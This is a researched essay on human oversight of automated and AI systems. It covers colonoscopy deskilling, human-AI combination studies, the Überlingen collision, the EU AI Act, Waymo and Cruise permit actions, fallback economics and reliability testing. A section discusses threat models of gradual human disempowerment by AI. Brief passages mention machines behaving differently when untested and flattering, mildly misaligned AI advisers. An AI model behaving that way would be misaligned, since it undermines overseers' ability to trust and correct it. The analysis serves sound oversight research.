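Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of how well doctors did without this help once it had become part of their routine. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted colonoscopies during the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted colonoscopies during the three months afterwards.

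That is a fall of about a fifth, and a missed adenoma can matter a great deal to the patient. But the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. The season had also changed. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

A later trial suggests the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

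| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last, so the doctors apparently neither lost skill nor gained any that lasted.

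This study is better designed than the Polish comparison, because the researchers planned it in advance and tracked each doctor, but it is not conclusive. The AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may have relied on it too little for their skills to decline. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, though it covered only six doctors. Rapid skill loss is plausible but unproven, and none of these studies can show what happens to doctors who work with AI for ten years.

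### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. It expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems.

| Combination compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 |
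| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| Whichever was better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

In these experiments, AI usually improved people's performance, but when the AI alone performed better than the person alone, involving the person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the experiments closely resemble the job of an overseer who decides whether to accept a machine's output.

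In one set of experiments, participants saw an AI's answer before giving their own. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, and their changes to the AI's answers on balance lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, and their changes raised accuracy from 73% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

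Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, had better results than choices between fixed options, though the average gain could have been due to chance.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and the results varied widely. AI has improved greatly since then, so it probably now outperforms people at more of these tasks, which would put those tasks in the last row of the table. But newer systems can also answer questions and discuss objections, and these experiments provide little evidence on whether that makes people better overseers.

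A large Swedish trial seems at first to contradict the meta-analysis. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists, in about 106,000 women. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Among women with extremely dense breasts, in whom tumours are harder to see, the figures were 71.1% and 60%.

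The abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the improvement didn't come from raising more false alarms. It adds that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload. *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screenings with AI and 1.76 without. This met the researchers' goal of showing that the rate would be no worse with AI.

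The trial and the meta-analysis are compatible. The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations usually beat people alone. The trial's comparison cannot show whether the AI would have done even better by itself.

The division of work also differed. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each judged the whole case, and then the person chose between the two judgements. In Sweden, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, a radiologist read every examination, and the AI selected which ones a second radiologist would also read. It also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed a gain on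 average, but they are too few to rule out chance.

The formula shows why sorting decisions by the machine's confidence can help. Suppose the machine that makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions flags its 1,000 lowest-confidence decisions, and these contain 70 of the errors. If the overseer reviews only those, with the same skill as before, she corrects 56 errors and spoils about nine correct decisions. That leaves 53 errors, compared with 119 when she reviewed everything. She may also concentrate better on a shorter queue.

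But nobody looks for the other 30 errors, so mistakes the machine makes with high confidence can escape review. An organisation can check for these by having people review a random sample of its high-confidence decisions. Moderation appeals also narrow the queue, but which cases get reviewed depends on which users complain.

### Conflicting orders at Überlingen

An overseer can do harm even when her instruction would have been safe by itself. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The two units coordinate, so if one crew gets an order to climb, the other gets an order to descend.

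The timeline comes from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts giving an order to descend | No order from the controller |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins descending | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain complies |
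| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | Descent continues |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | Descent continues |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller in Zurich was in a poor position to overrule anything. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, which managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his radar's visual conflict warning. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him. He said he had not noticed the Boeing crew's radio message that they were following a TCAS order to descend.

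The crews were also working under different rules. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and Learmount reported in Flight International that Russian authorities confirmed this order. DW reported that European officials believed international rules required the opposite, while Russian officials said pilots should consider both instructions before deciding. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

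The planes collided because the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the human controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart. Both crews would probably also have survived if they had ignored it, because the Boeing would have stayed at about 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed some 1,100 feet below.

Following TCAS is generally a better rule than following the controller, who may be late or may not know what TCAS has ordered. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Overriding a machine is especially risky when it coordinates several people, because the others act expecting everyone to comply. If crews decided case by case, as the Russian officials described, each would have to guess what the other was about to do.

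### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it safely.

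No provider has to comply with the rules for high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU announced in June, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that it had approved a delay. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

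In the formula's terms, Article 14 gives overseers the power to correct errors but sets no minimum for *c* and no maximum for *f*. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the article's duty concerning automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few. The provider must make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias appears in the organisation that uses the system, where managers set the workload and deadlines. That organisation must choose competent overseers, but this duty does not extend to it. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too heavily on a system often requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

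For certain biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm a false match 20% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only 4% of the time. But two officers who look at the same poor photograph and trust the software equally are more likely to make the same mistake, so the combined error rate would be higher than 4%. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate, even though a false match by these authorities can lead to an arrest.

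### When the nearest person takes the blame

An overseer who cannot prevent a failure may still have to answer for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this overseer to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and the people who built it.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of how much was left. The operators inferred from another tank that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. A presidential commission criticised how the plant was run, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without "human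 failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had tolerated faulty filters for weeks.

Green surveyed 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most evidence suggests people can't provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems and blame their staff afterwards.

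After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the technology had not failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, even officers who rejected nine in ten false matches would still accept about ten false matches for every four true ones. The investigation was poor, but the people who chose the system had given officers more false matches than careful checking could reliably catch.

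Blaming the nearest person is sometimes fair. The Korean baseball umpires who agreed to hide a missed call had control over what they told the players, so the league was right to punish them. The remedy for Elish's problem is therefore to match people's responsibility to the control they have, so that managers answer for the system they chose and the time they allowed for checking it.

Green's case against human oversight also has exceptions, some of which he cites himself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child neglect and abuse, one evaluation found that staff overrode many of its errors. He also cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. A person's judgement is most useful when it adds something the algorithm lacks, which is unlikely if she starts from the algorithm's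 answer.

Green proposes testing human oversight before relying on it, rather than simply removing the overseers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can in fact oversee it, first in laboratory tests with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Under such a rule, Nevada would have to justify five-minute reviews of unemployment rulings by showing that referees working at that speed catch the software's mistakes, rather than by relying on a referee's signature.

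## Taking authority back

An organisation that finds its overseers cannot catch a system's mistakes may want to take the decision back. People call four different actions a reversal. An override replaces one decision, as when YouTube restores a video. A suspension switches the system off for a time, as when the New York Stock Exchange stopped automatic execution in a fast-moving stock. A return to an earlier stage changes who decides from then on, as in Triple-A baseball in 2024. Narrowing leaves the system fewer decisions to make, as when Meta limited its proactive enforcement in 2025. All four actions appear among the five cases, but airline dispatch has none because airlines never gave software the decision.

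An organisation may be able to override a machine's decisions and still depend on it. Suppose a bank's software freezes 3,000 payments a day, and a clerk needs 20 minutes to examine one. A clerk can easily correct a single freeze, but making all 3,000 decisions by hand would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 clerks working eight-hour shifts.

### What a reversal needs

To take back authority over a decision, an organisation needs someone entitled to order the change, people who can still do the work, working equipment, and a way to notice that something is wrong. All four tend to weaken after a handover.

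People usually keep the formal right to order a reversal, but using it becomes expensive because customers come to expect the machine's speed and competitors match its prices. Staff may also not know when to use it, as happened at Knight Capital.

After a handover, people lose skills they no longer practise, and many leave. The supply of skilled people can shrink even before a handover, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage makes the handover more likely.

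The equipment for taking authority back includes procedures as well as hardware. Wimbledon, for example, had abolished its old review procedure before its line-calling system failed in 2025.

Faults become harder to notice after the handover because there are fewer human decisions to compare with the software's. While a bank's clerks and software both judge payments, a sudden rise in disagreements is a warning. Once only the software judges them, the bank depends on complaints to reveal faults. It could have clerks decide a small random sample of payments without seeing the software's answers, which would also keep them in practice.

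### When a fallback is worth its cost

Let *k* be the yearly cost of keeping a fallback, *p* the chance of needing it in a given year, and *L* the loss it would then avoid. It is worth keeping if

*k* < *pL*.

Suppose the bank can keep a team of trained clerks for $1 million a year. It estimates that a long software failure has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost $40 million without the clerks or $5 million with them. The clerks would save an expected $1.75 million a year (5% of $35 million), so the bank should keep them. If the chance of failure fell below about 2.9%, they would cost more than they were expected to save.

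The calculation assumes that the clerks can still do the job. If years without practice left them able to prevent only half the loss, they would be worth $875,000, which is less than they cost. Spending $200,000 a year on drills would be better than closing the team if the drills kept the clerks fully capable, because the team would then cost $1.2 million and still be worth $1.75 million.

Other people may also bear much of the loss. If $20 million of the $35 million would fall on customers and shops, the team is worth only $750,000 a year to the bank. The bank will close it, even though keeping it would be better overall. That is a good reason for a regulator to require a fallback.

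The rule also leaves out the value of learning. In 1974 the economists Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea of quasi-option value, the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that can't be preserved once it is cleared. An owner who waits a year can still clear it, and by then people may know more about what it is worth.

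Dismissing everyone who can make a decision resembles clearing the forest. Suppose an organisation would save $4 million in the first year by handing over a decision and dismissing them. In later years the handover would bring a gain of $30 million if the system is sound, which has a probability of 80%, or a loss of $50 million if it has a hidden flaw. In millions of dollars, committing now is worth

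4 + 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 50 = 18.

This would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since never handing over is worth nothing. But if a year of trials would reveal any flaw, the organisation could wait and then hand over only a sound system. Waiting is worth 0.8 × $30 million, or $24 million, so the quasi-option value is $6 million.

Waiting pays only if the organisation learns enough in the meantime. If a flaw has a chance *d* of being discovered during the year, waiting is worth 14 + 10*d* million dollars, which beats committing now only if *d* is above 40%. The chance could easily be lower than that for a flaw that appears only in rare emergencies.

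The organisation can hand over authority now and keep enough staff to take it back. If keeping them for the year costs $1 million, and a flaw would be found before it did much harm, this option is worth $27 million, more than either waiting or handing over without this fallback.

These refinements can matter less than the basic estimates. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It also warns, in discussing climate change, that delay can itself cause irreversible damage. The same warning applies to delaying any machine that would save lives.

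### Driverless cars and revocable permits

California authorizes driverless cars by permit, so it can later withdraw their authority to operate. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in April 2026 require manufacturers to test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase and heavy ones 500,000, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

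CBS News reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to expand to San Diego. According to Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can temporarily order all driverless cars out of an area, and a company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended.

Waymo stopped its freeway service in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. The service was starting to return by late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

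On 11 November the California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, limiting their authority to other roads. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order didn't cover. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) adds that testing with trained specialists would continue, so freeway driving went back to supervised testing.

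The ban may look perverse given Waymo's safety record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars, against 4.06 for human drivers.

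But an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose freeway construction zones made up 0.1% of Waymo's driving, and its cars were ten times as likely as people to injure someone there. If human drivers were equally safe everywhere, Waymo's overall advantage would fall only from 82% to 81%. The DMV could reasonably act before anyone was hurt, especially since Waymo's own pause had evidently not fixed the problem. But the ban will also lead some passengers to travel with human drivers instead, and only injury rates for freeway driving could show whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

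The DMV went further in 2023 with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

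The DMV could address the fault in Waymo's cars by barring them from one type of road. Road restrictions would not have resolved the DMV's complaint about Cruise, because a regulator that cannot trust a company's reports may not notice the next fault. A suspension can also become permanent if the company's owner stops funding the recovery, as happened with Cruise.

Both reversals were fairly easy for California because it still had millions of human drivers. If most Californians stopped learning to drive, permits would still give the DMV the right to take authority back, but that right would be much harder to use.

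### Whether small handovers can become irreversible together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society in roughly this way, through many handovers that each made sense when somebody chose them. No AI system would have to seize power. They make six claims:

1. Systems such as the economy, culture and the state shape everyone's future, and at present they broadly serve human interests.
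2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without people's work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
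6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to secure their own survival.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim, which Kulveit and colleagues support with the example of states funded by oil revenue. Such governments rely less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly.

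Competition makes the handover hard to reverse. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so its managers have good reason to drop the checks even if they would prefer that every company kept them. Remedies can also create new dependence. If the state supports displaced workers by taxing AI, those workers come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's authority to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it.

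*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would rationally do it, but does not specify where that threshold lies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so dependence on AI is not enough.

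*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes the sixth claim. It argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own capital, and the owners would receive the income from AI's work. A few people would more likely end up with most of the power. The notes estimate that everyone losing power even though technical alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They add that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people do.

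The point about ownership is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it does little to reassure people who own nothing. Ownership is also only formal authority. An owner who approves whatever an AI adviser proposes is in the same position as the benefits official who signs without reading. According to the notes, truthful AI advisers should warn owners in time, although competition could lead people to adopt flattering and mildly misaligned systems instead.

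Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse. People also organise against technologies that threaten them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers struck for rules on AI in 2023. Countries regulate AI differently, so a single worldwide path is unlikely. But Jedlička acknowledges that the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and describes how early choices can become locked in, which supports the paper's argument.

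The reversals so far support the critics in one respect, because people noticed problems and acted on them. California's DMV took six days to act after the incident on Route 101, and YouTube was bringing reviewers back within about six months.

But they acted under favourable conditions. Major League Baseball controlled the Triple-A trials, so no rival league could gain by keeping full ABS there. Waymo had to obey the DMV, and YouTube still had its human reviewers. In share trading, where firms compete on speed, reopening the New York floor returned only a small part of the market to people. These cases fit the view that competition makes handovers hard to reverse, but they are too few to be strong evidence. Each also involved only one kind of decision, so none tests the claim that failures spread between the economy, culture and the state.

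Better evidence would come from an organisation that tried to take back authority over a decision and failed because nobody could do the work any more. None of the five cases includes such a failure. Meta could provide one if a serious fault in its language models forced it to replace the reviewers it is now giving up.

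## How much evidence each stage requires

Authority is easier to withhold than to take back, so an organisation should collect its evidence before each step. How much it needs depends mainly on what happens after a mistake. A fraud filter can be wrong fairly often without harming customers if a clerk reads every recommendation carefully, but every mistake affects a customer if the filter freezes accounts itself and nobody can lift a freeze.

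| Stage | What the organisation should show | How a bank could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The advice improves people's decisions, and the machine's stated confidence is accurate | Compare clerks who see the software's scores with clerks who don't |
| Backup | The machine works when someone invokes it and doesn't repeat the human's mistakes | Run it on payments that clerks have judged wrongly |
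| Primary | Error rates are low enough for each type of case, and monitoring and appeals expose new faults quickly | Recheck a random sample of freezes every day |
| Sole | Serious failures are rare and limited in size, and a fallback works | Feed the system faulty data, and have staff practise taking over |

At the advisory stage, testing needs to include the clerks who use the software, because accurate advice is useless if it only repeats what they already know. The scores should also be calibrated, which takes little data to check. A sample of 400 payments scoring 0.9 would give the share of fraud among all payments with that score to within about three percentage points.

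A backup is valuable only if it is right when the human is wrong. Suppose clerks misjudge 5% of payments and the software misjudges 2%. Both will be wrong on one payment in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but on 20 in 1,000 if the clerks also misjudge every payment the software does. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People and software probably differ more than two programs do, but software that learned from clerks' past decisions may have learned their mistakes too.

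At the primary stage, measuring the error rate for each type of case requires a large test. A type of payment that makes up 1% of a 30,000-payment test appears only 300 times, which is too few to reveal much about rare errors. Monitoring must also detect faults quickly. Suppose the software freezes 3,000 payments a day, staff recheck 100 of them, and a fault raises the share of wrong freezes from 1% to 2%. Over two weeks, staff would find about 28 wrong freezes instead of 14, which is a fairly clear warning, but the software would have made 420 extra wrong freezes by then. Rechecking 500 a day would give a similar warning in about three days, after 90 extra wrong freezes.

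### The rule of three

A simple formula shows how long a clean record has to be. If a machine fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a machine failing at that rate would complete it no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 3/*p*, approximately.

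The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the tester can be 95% confident that the machine fails less than once in 1,000 cases.

Suppose the bank will tolerate a harmful freeze in a fraction *h* of decisions, such as 1 in 10,000, and a clerk catches a share *c* of the machine's errors. The machine's error rate can then be as high as *h*/(1 − *c*), and the bank needs about 3(1 − *c*)/*h* trials without an error as evidence that the rate is no higher.

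| Share of errors the clerk catches | Highest tolerable machine error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 40% | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |
| None, because nobody reviews the decisions | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Removing a clerk who catches 80% of errors therefore multiplies the necessary evidence by five. The middle row shows a risk at the primary stage, because people tend to catch fewer errors as machines improve. A bank that assumes its clerk catches 80% of errors when she catches only 40% would stop testing after a third of the trials it needs. The bank can measure *c* by planting errors. If a clerk catches 14 planted errors out of 14, the bank can be 95% confident that she catches at least 80% of errors like those, though real errors may be harder to spot.

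The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 6,000 payments come in 600 batches of ten nearly identical payments, the test provides little more evidence than 600 independent trials, which is only enough to show that the error rate is below 1 in 200. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the machine will face, and that the machine behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

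Finally, it assumes that the clerk never wrongly overrides a correct decision. If she did so once in 10,000 decisions, and her mistakes were as harmful as the machine's, her mistakes alone would use up the bank's whole allowance.

A good machine can fail this test by bad luck. One that errs once in 20,000 decisions, a tenth of the error rate the bank can accept with the clerk in place, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 6,000 trials. If the bank allowed one error, it would need about 9,500 trials for the same confidence. The bank must choose the rule before testing, and it can't keep trying new versions until one passes. If it tested 20 machines that each erred once in 2,000 decisions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

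The rule also shows how little some official thresholds can prove. The 50,000 miles required in a Californian testing phase can screen out poor systems, but they cannot establish that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. A car that covered them without a crash would have shown only that it crashes less than about once in 17,000 miles. Human drivers in the independent study of Waymo crashed about once in 246,000 miles, and showing that a car does better than that would take roughly 740,000 miles without a crash.

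### Where testing runs out

Some systems need failure rates so low that no practical amount of testing could confirm them. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to about 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

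They also checked whether developers could shorten the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one real program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Running three versions of a program and taking a majority vote also doesn't avoid the need for extensive testing, because it would take just as much testing to show that the versions rarely enough fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

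Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using probabilities for what an observer should believe. If the observer starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *x* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *x*).

On its own, a year without failures gives only an even chance of a second such year. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

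These limits affect some handovers much more than others. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could be enough for a system that makes one decision a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A bank can likewise run 30,000 old payments through its software in minutes, but finding out which decisions were right takes longer.

Mathematical proof can sometimes show that a system has a property for every input in a stated range, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a program called Reluplex, which researchers used to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. But a proof establishes only the properties that somebody has written down, and nobody can write down a complete set for a task like recognising hate speech.

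*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks the verifiable risk thresholds found in aviation. The criticism is fair, but aviation's thresholds are harder to verify than it suggests. The aircraft software standard, DO-178, relies on a disciplined, traceable development process. If Butler and Finelli are right, nobody could confirm the strictest thresholds by testing the finished software.

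Most organisations can do more by limiting the damage from each failure than by trying to show that failures are rare. Knight Capital could not have tested its trading router for every fault, but it could have tested a limit that blocked excess orders. At the sole stage, where the AI decides alone, evidence that such limits work may be more useful than evidence from another million successful decisions.

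### Why success at one stage does not carry over

A good record at the advisory stage is partly due to the people who rejected the bad advice. Suppose a bank's software recommends freezing 10,000 payments, 500 of them wrongly, and clerks reject 400 of the wrong recommendations. Only about 1% of the 9,600 freezes that go ahead are mistakes. If the bank then lets the software freeze payments by itself, the share of mistakes rises to 5%, although the software hasn't changed.

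The bank can avoid this error by counting the recommendations that clerks rejected. Learning what would have happened under the choice nobody made is harder. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined whether an algorithm could predict better than New York City bail judges which defendants would fail to appear in court. The records showed what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released, a gap known as the "selective labels" problem.

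The missing outcomes can badly mislead an algorithm if judges notice things that the records leave out. Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants, jails the 50 who seem most unreliable and releases the rest. If 20% of the released group miss court, an algorithm trained on the records will estimate the risk for all young defendants at 20%. But if 60% of the jailed group would also have missed court, the true figure is 40%. An algorithm that replaced the judge would base its releases on a rate that depended on her judgement, but it couldn't identify the defendants she would have jailed.

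Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using differences between judges. Judges received broadly similar cases, but some released many more defendants than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose more of them to jail, until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. Everyone the algorithm left free had actually been released, so the researchers knew how they had behaved and could compare the algorithm directly with the stricter judge. The algorithm did better, and the study's simulations suggested that it could cut missed court appearances by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed appearances.

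The direct comparison can test jailing some of the people a lenient judge released, but not releasing people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Estimates of how many more people an algorithm could safely release therefore depend more on assumptions.

People also adapt to a new decision-maker. Korean pitchers began throwing higher after the machine started calling balls and strikes. A fraudster has much more to gain from adapting than a pitcher. If criminals discover that the software never freezes payments below $300, they will send many payments of $299. This behavior won't appear in past data, because criminals had no reason to look for the software's weaknesses while clerks made the decisions.

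### Silent running, random audits and limited rollout

An organisation can run a machine silently, recording what it would have decided while people continue to decide. Hawk-Eye did something close to this when it recorded bounces at tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls. Silent running measures the machine's errors before people filter them out, without exposing anyone to them. It cannot show how people would respond to the machine, or how choices that nobody made would have turned out.

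Random exceptions can supply some of those outcomes. The bank could let through a random 200 of the payments under $50 that it would normally freeze, and see how many turn out to be fraudulent. The experiment would cost at most $10,000, and the bank could reimburse the victims. The bank would learn little about large payments, though, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random. When exceptions would be too risky, experts can instead investigate a random sample of cases without knowing what the machine decided.

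After silent running, the organisation can give the machine authority over a small share of cases and then increase that share. Of the three remedies, only this one shows how customers and criminals respond, provided each step lasts long enough for them to do so. If the bank picks the first branches at random, it can also compare them with the remaining branches.

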